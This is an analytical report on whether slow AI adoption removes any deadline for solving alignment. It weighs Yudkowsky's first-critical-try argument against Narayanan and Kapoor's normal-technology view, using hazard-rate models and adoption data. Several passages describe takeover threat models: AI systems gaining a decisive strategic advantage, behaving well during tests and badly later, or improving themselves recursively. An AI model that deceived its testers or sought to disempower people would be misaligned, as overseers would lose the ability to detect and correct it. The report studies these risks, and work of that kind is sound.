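# Does gradual AI diffusion remove the deadline for solving alignment?

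## The deadline argument and the objection from gradual diffusion

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, and it is also the name of the research that pursues this goal. A misaligned system acts against that intent. This can happen without a malfunction or a malicious user, because the objective the system ended up with does not match what people wanted. Everyday cases are minor, such as a chatbot that produces insults, but safety researchers worry about far more capable systems causing harm on the scale of a civilisation.

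Many people who work on alignment think the problem has a deadline. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), in which Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced a team to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people) within four years, by the middle of 2027. They reasoned that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and that existing alignment methods relied on human supervision, which would fail once the systems were much smarter than their supervisors. A podcast episode about the plan, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), lists "Four year deadline" among its topics.

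Critics of the deadline argument reply that AI spreads slowly through firms and institutions, or that it improves in small steps. On either view, danger builds gradually and no particular date matters much.

The dispute depends on three terms that people often use loosely. An AI system's capabilities are the tasks it can carry out, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Deployment is putting a system to real use, inside or outside the company that built it. Diffusion is the social process by which use of a technology spreads through people, firms and institutions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan illustrates the sequence from capability to diffusion in a set of slides, *AI as Normal Technology*. The large language model is an invention that brings new capabilities. A code editor built on such a model is a product. Individuals who write simple apps with the editor are early adopters,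 and broader changes in how people live and work come last.

### The argument for a deadline

Stated in steps, the argument runs as follows.

- D1. Above some level of capability, misaligned AI systems could cause an irreversible catastrophe.
- D2. AI systems will reach that level at some date.
- D3. Mistakes made from then on cannot be corrected afterwards.
- D4. So alignment must be solved before that date.

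Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, probably the best-known version of the deadline argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that matches or outdoes people across a wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky holds an extreme form of D1, that running an unaligned system at a dangerous level of intelligence kills everyone. He defines that level by what a system could do, for example get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. D3 follows from the same idea, because developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems but can't learn from an error that kills everyone, so the "first critical try" has to succeed.

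D1 and D3 are different claims, even though an irreversible catastrophe is by definition one that nobody corrects. A system might pass the dangerous level and misbehave, and its developers might notice and retrain it before anything terrible happens. D1 is compatible with that outcome because it concerns only what could happen, but D3 implies that the outcome is impossible, or at least that nobody should count on it. Someone can therefore accept that advanced AI might kill everyone and still reject the deadline because they think the first dangerous mistakes will probably be survivable.

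On D2, Yudkowsky argues that no single developer controls the date, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline unless progress in hardware and software stopped worldwide. He also treats the time limit and the single try as separate difficulties. He thinks alignment would still be a terrifying challenge by historical standards even with unlimited safe attempts in a fixed time, or unlimited time for a single attempt. So a critic who shows that developers get many attempts would still need to show that they have enough time to use them.

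People disagree about what counts as solving alignment by the deadline. Yudkowsky has a very low standard: he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out some decisive piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks researchers are not on course to achieve even that. Sutskever and Leike counted the problem as solved only with evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety communities. Two people who agree on D1 to D3 can therefore still disagree by years about how much work must be done before the deadline.

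One softer version of the deadline argument keeps the urgency of D4 but drops the cut-off. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a race between AI progress and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He bet that interpretability would provide a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He added that the race was not all-or-nothing, since each advance in interpretability makes a good outcome more likely.

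Some calls to slow AI development still assume a cut-off, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. He hoped to gain a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). This is D2 without a date. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, named neither a date nor a level. It warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and it asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. In this form, the worry is about how fast capabilities advance relative to safety work, and a calendar date is only one way to express it.

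### The objection

The reply from gradual diffusion also has three premises.

- G1. Harm comes from the deployment of AI systems, not from their development.
- G2. Deployment spreads gradually.
- G3. Each step gives feedback and time to correct.
- G4. So no single date exists by which alignment must be finished.

Its main source is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transform a society, but over decades and with people and institutions keeping control.

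On G1, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks both arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They conclude that the speed of progress in AI methods does not directly affect the impacts. The word "primarily" makes the first claim weaker than G1, which has no exceptions, and one sufficiently bad exception is enough for the deadline argument. On G2, they argue that AI can diffuse only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, whatever the technology can do.

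Their example for G3 is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If the robot took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its operators would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system consequential work only after it has done less critical work reliably, so on this view adoption is a long series of tests. This directly contradicts D3. It is harder to say how well the argument holds for a system that behaves well during the tests and badly later. The authors regard such deception as an engineering problem.

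The step from G1 to G2 can confuse deployment with diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor insist are different in a later guide to their view on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but people take years to change how they work. G2 is therefore plausible for diffusion but often false for deployment, and G1 is about deployment. The argument works only if the harm in question grows with the breadth and depth of use, as it would if the danger came from handing important decisions to unreliable systems across a whole economy. Slow diffusion gives no protection against a harm that one system could cause in one place on the day it goes into service.

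In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. The economic argument is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument, which does not rest on slow adoption alone, is that people can keep control of AI systems without solving alignment, through limits on access, monitoring, and stronger defences where harm would occur. If that is right, D4 fails regardless of timing, because safety does not depend on finishing alignment. Someone who cites slow diffusion as the reason not to worry about alignment is usually using the economic argument to support a conclusion that depends on the safety argument.

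### AGI and the Manhattan Project

The most explicit denial of a critical date is *AGI is not a milestone*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in AI as Normal Technology in May 2025. They reject the idea that AI development has a point after which humanity can no longer stay in control, and they base their case on a contrast with the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a working nuclear bomb made sense as a milestone for two reasons. Success was observable, because anyone who saw the explosion would know the project had succeeded. The impact was also immediate, because the bomb helped bring a quick end to the Second World War and changed relations between the great powers. They think AGI will have neither property, though many people expect it to have both.

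They support their claim about observability partly with the reception of o3, a model that OpenAI had just released. Some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw marginal improvement. They argue that better definitions would not settle such disputes. A definition by economic effect, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world, so no laboratory test of a system can show that it has been met. Researchers who look instead for humanlike understanding inside a system have no good way to observe it. The remaining option is benchmark scores, which developers can raise without making the system useful. On impact, they argue that a company that declares it has built AGI will still have to wait for products, trained workers, reorganised firms and new laws, so the announcement does not change what businesses or policymakers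 should do.

The point about observability weakens the deadline argument less than it first appears to, because a threshold may exist even if nobody can see it, and an invisible threshold is harder to prepare for. D1 also doesn't depend on any definition of AGI. Yudkowsky specifies the dangerous level by listing particular abilities, and a system could have one of them while experts still disagreed about whether to call it AGI.

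The objection therefore depends on the claim that no level of capability has an immediate impact. For catastrophic risk, that claim depends on a distinction between capability and power, where power is the ability to change the world and depends partly on the access people give a system. If people can always withhold that access, then no level of capability is enough by itself to take control from them.

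The authors acknowledge some limits to their claim. Neither essay covers military AI, an awkward omission given the comparison with the atomic bomb. They also allow that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might lead to unbounded speedups in AI methods and some sudden impacts even while diffusion stays slow. They want early warning systems for it. They think it is unlikely to lead to superintelligence, but they concede in a footnote to the later guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens.

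### Two different curves

The claim that AI is gradual can be about adoption or capability, and people who cite it against the deadline often confuse the two. The normal-technology view is about adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods might improve suddenly, and they say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their position.

The continuous-takeoff view holds that each generation of AI systems will be somewhat more capable than the one before, without large jumps. Capability may still grow quickly, and the view implies nothing about how quickly firms will adopt the systems. It also supports a different version of the objection that does not need G1. If the next system differs only a little from the current one, its failures should resemble those developers have already seen, whether or not it has spread through the economy. Both versions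 depend on G3, the premise about feedback and correction.

OpenAI has publicly moved toward this view. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to regard AGI as a single discontinuous moment, but now sees the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Under the earlier view, it made sense to practise for that moment by withholding even weak models, as OpenAI at first did with GPT-2 in 2019. Under the current view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one in use. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that it deployed weaker systems to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, though it did not promise to eliminate them.

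In the document that sets out the continuous view, OpenAI still lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms, and warns that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. A footnote to *Hello World*, the opening post of OpenAI's alignment blog, adds that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. This is close to D4, but with a condition on deployment instead of a date.

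Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more pessimistic. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that he strongly expects, based on internal results that outsiders cannot check, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He warned that alignment may not advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence, and judged that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Smooth growth does little to reassure him if it is fast enough. He also expects further "capability jumps" in the next few years, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI's description of a steady series of advances.

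The report next defines "deadline", since D2 and D4 both depend on the definition. It then tests G2 against the evidence on adoption, and G1 by asking whether danger arises only after deployment. It weighs G3 against D3 by considering the prospect of repeated chances, and tests D1 by considering losses that are gradual but irreversible. Finally, it tests G4 and D4 by examining the case for many deadlines and what remains of the race.

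## What makes a date a deadline

D2 and D4 both refer to a date, but people who argue about that date often mean different things by it. Some mean a calendar year. Others mean a level of capability, whenever it arrives, or the last moment at which anyone could still prevent a catastrophe. A deadline can also be a period in which catastrophe is especially likely, even without an exact moment. An argument against one kind of deadline may not refute the others.

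### Calendar dates and capability levels

A calendar date is the simplest deadline to state, but the danger doesn't come from the date itself. OpenAI based its 2027 target on a guess about when superintelligence might arrive. Governments might also delay its arrival. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, not a prediction, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems.

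In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo said that alignment is probably solvable but that he doesn't expect anyone to solve it in time. The plan would let the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. It would then set a condition instead of a date, because superintelligence would be built when alignment is ready, whatever year that is.

Yudkowsky's deadline is a capability level. *AGI Ruin* describes the level with examples, and *On first critical tries in AI alignment* defines the deadline more exactly as the first point at which AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they could disempower humanity if they tried. People depend on the systems' motives to prevent a takeover only after that point.

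This level depends partly on how well the rest of the world can resist AI systems. Better defences push the deadline back because a system needs more capability to overcome them. The level also depends on whether one system acts alone, several coordinate, or many seek power separately. The essay considers a loss of control easier to avoid when separate attempts are spread over a long period than when they come close together, because people have time to notice and correct each one. It also warns that people may not know when they have reached the critical point.

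"AGI" is a poor name for the level. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls it a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. AI systems are much better at some tasks than others, so they could meet one common definition years before another. Toner recommends naming a specific milestone and explaining why it would change things. Her examples include AI that fully automates AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI that could dispense with humans because it no longer needs them for energy or chips. Her criticism is a good reason to stop treating AGI as a deadline, but either of these milestones could still be one.

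### The point of no return

A point of no return is the time after which nobody can prevent a catastrophe. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines it slightly more weakly, as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. He argues that this day matters more for planning than the day of takeover, and that it might come years earlier.

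He gives three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rivals will soon build and release their own. The rival systems might take years to conquer the world, but nobody could stop them. In the second, weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy, and they make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development or keeping AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments can't take the risk seriously, although AI is not yet very capable at anything else.

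Kokotajlo's example of AI spreading through the economy poses a problem for the objection from gradual diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow adoption as a source of time and feedback, but in the example adoption gradually removes the political ability to act on that feedback. The example is only a scenario, though, and political opposition is only weakly irreversible, since a bad enough accident could change voters' minds in a week.

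The point of no return might also pass without any sign in economic statistics. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that this point is reasonably likely to come before world GDP starts to grow noticeably faster than usual, though the author doesn't consider the arguments conclusive. If so, modest growth is weak evidence that plenty of time is left.

D4 requires this kind of deadline, because safeguards that arrive after the point of no return are useless by definition. But Kokotajlo allows that influence over the future might fade over several years rather than disappear at a single point, and even that the loss may have begun already. Nobody can know the date in advance, either. At best, people can estimate how likely they are to lose control in a given month or year.

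### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

That estimate is a hazard rate, which actuaries use for deaths and engineers use for breakdowns. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens at time t, if it has not happened already. If the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control over AI, it happens when people can no longer regain control, which may be well before the worst harm.

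The cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over time, or the area under its curve. To turn H into a probability, let S be the chance that no catastrophe has happened so far. In a short time dt, S falls by h(t) × S × dt, because a catastrophe can only happen if it hasn't already. Solving this gives S = e^(−H), so the chance of catastrophe is

1 − e^(−H).

In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), an economic model of AI regulation, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. The probability almost equals H while H is small, but falls further below it as H grows. An H of 1 means a 63% chance, and a 75% chance requires an H of about 1.39.

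Even a low hazard rate adds up to a high risk if it lasts for years. At 0.01 a month, the cumulative hazard H reaches 1.2 after ten years, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the risk from each leading company at a level such as 1% a month. Gan points out that a monthly cap limits the total risk only loosely, and that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit it directly.

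People often give a single probability for the whole century, which doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. Globaia's *How It Could Go* converts some forecasts from a 2022 tournament into yearly rates. The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year, and the 0.38% chance given by superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) becomes about 1 in 20,000. But the conversion assumes that every year is equally dangerous, which people who believe in a deadline deny.

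Gan's scenario has the opposite shape. It covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With development at full speed, the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end. (The hazard is a rate, so it can be above 1. At a constant 1.20 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month would be about 70%.) Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI, has the same concentration of hazard in its baseline.

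The curve in this scenario is smooth, but safeguards would avoid most of the danger if they arrived in month 12 and none of it if they arrived in month 18, so in practice there is a deadline. It is unclear how likely such a curve is, because Gan takes the total risk of 75% from the AI Futures Project, chooses the shape of the curve, and describes the magnitudes as judgments, not estimates.

Gan also separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it accumulates as long as the model is there. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Slower development therefore leaves step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer.

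A one-month pause therefore reduces cumulative hazard by about mA − w, where m is the fraction of later hazard removed by a month of safety research during the pause, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start of Gan's scenario, with the usual share of computing power in safety research, the reduction is 0.117. After month 15.9, a pause increases cumulative hazard because the current model is so dangerous and so little of the hazard still lies ahead, so even the option to pause can have a deadline. This result assumes that developers resume the same path after the pause.

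### A model of gradual adoption

In Gan's scenario, danger depends on capability. The objection from gradual diffusion is that danger depends on use, so testing it requires a different model. The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a forecast.

Suppose AI adoption rises linearly from zero to full over W years. The hazard rises with it, from zero to h per year at full adoption, and then stays level. In year L, safeguards arrive that remove the hazard completely. G1 and G2 both hold fully in this model, since all the danger comes from use and use spreads gradually.

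While adoption is still rising, the hazard at time t is ht/W. Its graph is a sloping line, and the area under it up to year L is a triangle with base L and height hL/W. So for L up to W,

H = hL²/(2W).

If the safeguards arrive later than that, the whole period of rising adoption contributes hW/2 and every further year adds h, which gives

H = h(L − W/2).

Take W = 20, so that full adoption needs two decades, and compare a low hazard with a high one.

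| Year in which safeguards arrive | Chance of catastrophe if h = 0.02 | Chance of catastrophe if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 46% |
| 10 | 5% | 92% |
| 20 | 18% | over 99.9% |

The low-hazard column fits the critics' picture well. Delay increases the danger, and 18% would be a terrible risk to take, but nobody could point to a year by which the work had to be finished. With the high hazard, safeguards avoid nearly all the danger if they arrive in the first year, but come too late in most cases if they arrive in the tenth. Adoption is equally gradual in both columns. In year 5 it is only a quarter complete, but with h = 1 the chance of catastrophe is already close to a half.

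An effective deadline is the time by which safeguards must exist to avoid most of the cumulative risk, even though no single date marks a jump. A convenient place to put it is where H reaches 1. Setting hL²/(2W) equal to 1 gives

L = √(2W/h).

This formula holds only if the date it gives is no later than W, which requires h to be at least 2/W. With W = 20 and h = 1, the effective deadline is 6.3 years. With W = 20 and h = 0.02, h is below the minimum of 0.1, so the other formula applies, and H doesn't reach 1 until year 60, forty years after adoption is complete.

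The effective deadline grows with the square root of the time adoption takes, so diffusion that is four times slower only doubles it. In the high-hazard case, the deadline would move from 6.3 years to 12.6 if adoption took 80 years instead of 20. This is because the danger depends on both how widely people use AI and how long they have been exposed to it, and both increase each year. Evidence that firms are adopting AI much more slowly than expected is therefore a reason to move the deadline back, but by a smaller proportion than the slowdown in adoption.

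The cost of one more year's delay also differs between the cases. While adoption is rising, the chance of catastrophe grows at the rate

(hL/W) × e^(−H),

which is the hazard at that time multiplied by the chance that nothing has happened yet. In the low-hazard case, waiting from year 10 to year 11 costs about 1 percentage point. In the high-hazard case, the cost peaks at about 14 points a year, around year 4.5. It then falls to about 4 points a year by year 10, but only because the catastrophe has probably happened already. At that stage a low cost of delay is no comfort.

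So even without a jump, there is a deadline if the hazard is high relative to how fast people can correct the problem. If they could install complete safeguards within a year, even a hazard of 1 per year at full adoption would give only a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. If they needed ten years, the same hazard would almost certainly be fatal. We can't tell which of these situations we are in just from knowing that adoption is smooth.

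Some people who work on AI risk believe in hazard rates close to 1 per year. The AI Futures Project's 75% over 18 months averages about 0.9 a year. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats 75% as the upper end of a range and also uses 25%, which averages about 0.19 a year over the same period. In the adoption model with W = 20, that lower rate would put the effective deadline at about 14 years. These figures indicate only the rough size of h, because they concern the most capable systems and not the spread of AI through the economy. The tournament experts' 1 in 2,500 a year is far below even the low-hazard case.

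Setting the deadline at H = 1 is also a choice, and a lax one, since it accepts a 63% chance of catastrophe. A society that would tolerate only 5% has about ten years in the low-hazard case and 17 months in the high-hazard one. People disagree about how much risk is worth taking, so two people could agree on the whole hazard curve and still set deadlines years apart. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, goes much further. He considers mainly the interests of people alive now, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

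### What the model leaves out

Real safeguards would probably be partial. Suppose that in the high-hazard case they remove 90% of the hazard from year 5 onward. The chance of catastrophe by year 10 is then 56% instead of 92%, but the remaining hazard keeps accumulating as adoption continues. Safeguards may also improve a little every year, and the outcome then depends on whether they improve faster than exposure grows. In Gan's scenario, for example, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

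The model also can't account for people learning from accidents, because it fixes L in advance. In practice, a serious but survivable failure might frighten governments and companies into introducing safeguards sooner, which would support the critics' case. The model treats catastrophe as a single event, although damage might instead accumulate until it crosses a threshold.

Hazard before adoption would weaken the case that gradual diffusion removes the deadline. If AI systems inside the companies that build them create a constant hazard of 0.05 a year, that hazard adds 0.5 to H over ten years, however slowly everyone else adopts the technology, and a larger W would not reduce it. On its own, it would mean a 39% chance of catastrophe, compared with 5% from adoption in the low-hazard case.

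Finally, nobody knows h. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.02 or 1. Without safeguards, the chance of catastrophe by year 10 is then the average of 5% and 92%, or about 48%, and nearly all of that comes from the case where h is 1. If ten years pass safely, the probability that h is 1 falls from 50% to about 8%. Survival would be good evidence that the critics were right, but people who have to decide in the first year won't have that evidence.

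Estimates can change quickly, too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. If both estimates cover the same period, the cumulative hazard fell eight- to tenfold. In the formula for the effective deadline, reducing h that much would make the deadline about three times as distant. Adoption would have to be eight to ten times slower to have the same effect.

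## How fast AI is spreading through firms and institutions

Premise G2 is that deployment spreads gradually. In the adoption model, this means W, the number of years until full adoption, is large. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected this to take decades because AI has to pass many bottlenecks before it has its effects.

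### Speed limits at each stage

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its wider effects into invention, innovation (turning methods into products), adoption (one person, team or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion. They argue that something different slows each stage.

Invention can be quick, but some knowledge depends on trials with people, such as tests of drugs or economic policies, and societies probably won't let developers scale up such experiments at will. Innovation is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human after only a few hours of practice. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving produces better data, which is then used to improve the driving. But this has taken more than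 two decades, because developers couldn't safely make each round of real driving much larger than the one before.

That limit may not be permanent. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to the essay, Scott Alexander and his colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. They conclude that self-driving took so long because current AI systems need so much data, and they see no reason why future systems should need as much. This is a good reply about learning to drive, but it doesn't cover the time people take to accept a driverless car. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider self-driving cars already safer than human drivers, but note that the cars still meet resistance.

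The later stages depend on people and organisations. People need time to change their habits and learn what a product does badly. Organisations usually need longer, because much of what they know exists only in their employees' heads, and each may have to work out for itself how to use AI. Better technology doesn't remove every barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

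Their main historical evidence is Paul David's analysis of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners found that electric power alone did little for efficiency. The gains came after industries learned by experiment to redesign whole factories around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people.

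This is weaker evidence for G2 than it seems. Electricity took 40 years to raise productivity, but if dynamos were already everywhere, their use had spread well before the benefits arrived. A badly wired motor could electrocute someone the day the owner connected it, whether or not the factory had become more efficient. If the dangers of AI also come with use, they could grow much faster than its economic benefits.

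### High-stakes decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor have more direct evidence that institutions are slow to trust AI where errors are serious. For an earlier paper, they listed about 50 applications that predict people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most still use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression on a fairly small set of hand-picked variables. More complex machine learning is rare, and they found no use of transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots.

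"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety is a major reason AI spreads slowly in high-stakes settings, because complex models can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The health-software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. Its predictions therefore relied partly on a sign that a doctor had already spotted the illness, and that sign was missing when an early warning would have been useful.

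The Epic case is a good argument for caution, but the failure appeared in hospitals, after the tool had passed its tests. Similarly, automated trading may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, and new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading automatically, came after the crash. Some regulation now works in advance, including the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect diffusion to stay slow in high-stakes uses. But these rules are easiest to apply when an institution buys a system for a stated purpose, and people can use a general-purpose chatbot for serious work without telling anyone.

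### Access and intensity of use

Most statistics on AI adoption count everyone who uses it, however rarely. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, 40% of US adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024. But most of them used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The study estimated a gain in labour productivity of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that people got about 25% more done in the hours when they used AI.

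Use has spread since then. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which brings together several surveys, 62% of people reported using generative AI for work or personal purposes in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users said they used it every week, but only a quarter said every day, so daily users were about 16% of everyone surveyed. The evidence on use at work is less clear. Hartley and colleagues reported a decrease in recent surveys, while Gallup and a team of Bick, Blandin and Deming reported continued growth towards 50%.

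It is hard to tell whether generative AI is spreading fast by historical standards. It reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three years. But the comparison ignores how many hours people spent on each, and chatbots can be free, while computers were expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, on some measures, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer. They also give little weight to ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, because people don't reorganise their work that quickly.

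ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, show the gap between access and use. Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI released these models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, although users hadn't acquired new skills or habits. The barrier was largely a result of product design rather than slow human learning. Other barriers, such as the law on medical devices, will be harder to remove.

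Software engineering is the clearest case of fast adoption. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), an essay from AI as Normal Technology, calls adoption there "exceptionally rapid" but finds no evidence that AI has caused mass layoffs. It divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, and argues that AI mainly shortens the second step. When Snap laid off about 1,000 people in April 2026, its chief executive cited AI and said that it generated 65% of the company's new code. But an activist investor had been demanding cost cuts, and 150 of the lost jobs were in various roles in the augmented reality division, whereas cuts due to AI should have fallen on programmers across the company.

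If the essay is right, even very fast adoption can affect employment slowly. But the example also counts against G2, because a whole profession adopted AI quickly in a sector with very few regulatory barriers. Employment figures don't show whether programmers check the code AI writes, or what they let coding agents do without supervision.

### The argument from the boldest adopters

Alexander and his colleagues accept that some institutions will resist AI for as long as they can. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Their opening example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. By their account, X released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept relying on it for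 factual questions.

They also argue that individuals can bypass their institutions. Before a hospital uses a sepsis tool, it has to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its systems and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot can type in the treatment plan. Because general-purpose AI can do some of what a paralegal or a junior adviser does, people can fit it into their work without reorganising anything, and they often do so against company policy.

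The AI Futures Project supports this with figures from 2025 or earlier that measure quite different things. It expects most of them to keep rising.

| Group | Reported figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | Any use for this purpose |
| Legal professionals | Adoption rose from 19% to 79% in a year | Any use |
| Programmers | 62% used AI to help write code | Any use for this purpose |
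| Microsoft | AI wrote 30% of its code | Share of output |
| Government employees | 51% used AI daily or several times a week | Frequency of use |
| US Defense Department | Contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies | Spending |

None of these figures measures authority, meaning how far people let an AI system decide or act without checking it. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is so far below the 76% figure for doctors that the two surveys must have asked about different things or reached different kinds of doctors. In any case, a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, and can be liable for malpractice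 if it is wrong.

AI can also have a lot of authority over a decision with very few hours of use. When the Trump administration announced tariffs in 2025, several news outlets reported that AI might have determined the rates, because the odd formula matched what four popular models recommended. The government denied it but wouldn't say who had done the calculation. If a staff member copied the formula from a chatbot, a single session influenced world trade while adding almost nothing to the total hours of AI use. The example is unproven, but it shows why Alexander and his colleagues don't accept time spent as a measure of importance.

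Alexander and his colleagues base most of their case on adoption by governments, armed forces, and AI companies, which can use their own models as soon as they work. The evidence for governments and armed forces is thin. Government employees who use AI frequently could be using it to draft emails, and a military contract shows only an intention to use AI for something. Alexander and his colleagues also concede that industry faces more barriers, especially where firms would have to build robots or refit factories.

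Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer point by point because they thought the reply mostly missed their arguments. On diffusion, the two sides disagree more about which facts matter than about the facts themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how long people across the whole economy use AI and what they use it for, while the AI Futures Project focuses on what a few powerful organisations do with it.

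### Which curve matters for risk

Access to AI, hours of use and the authority given to AI systems grow at different rates. Access grows fastest, and authority varies most. A hospital may spend years testing a system before letting it influence treatment, while a start-up can let an agent change its software on the first day. Whether G2 is true therefore depends on which of the three a particular harm tracks.

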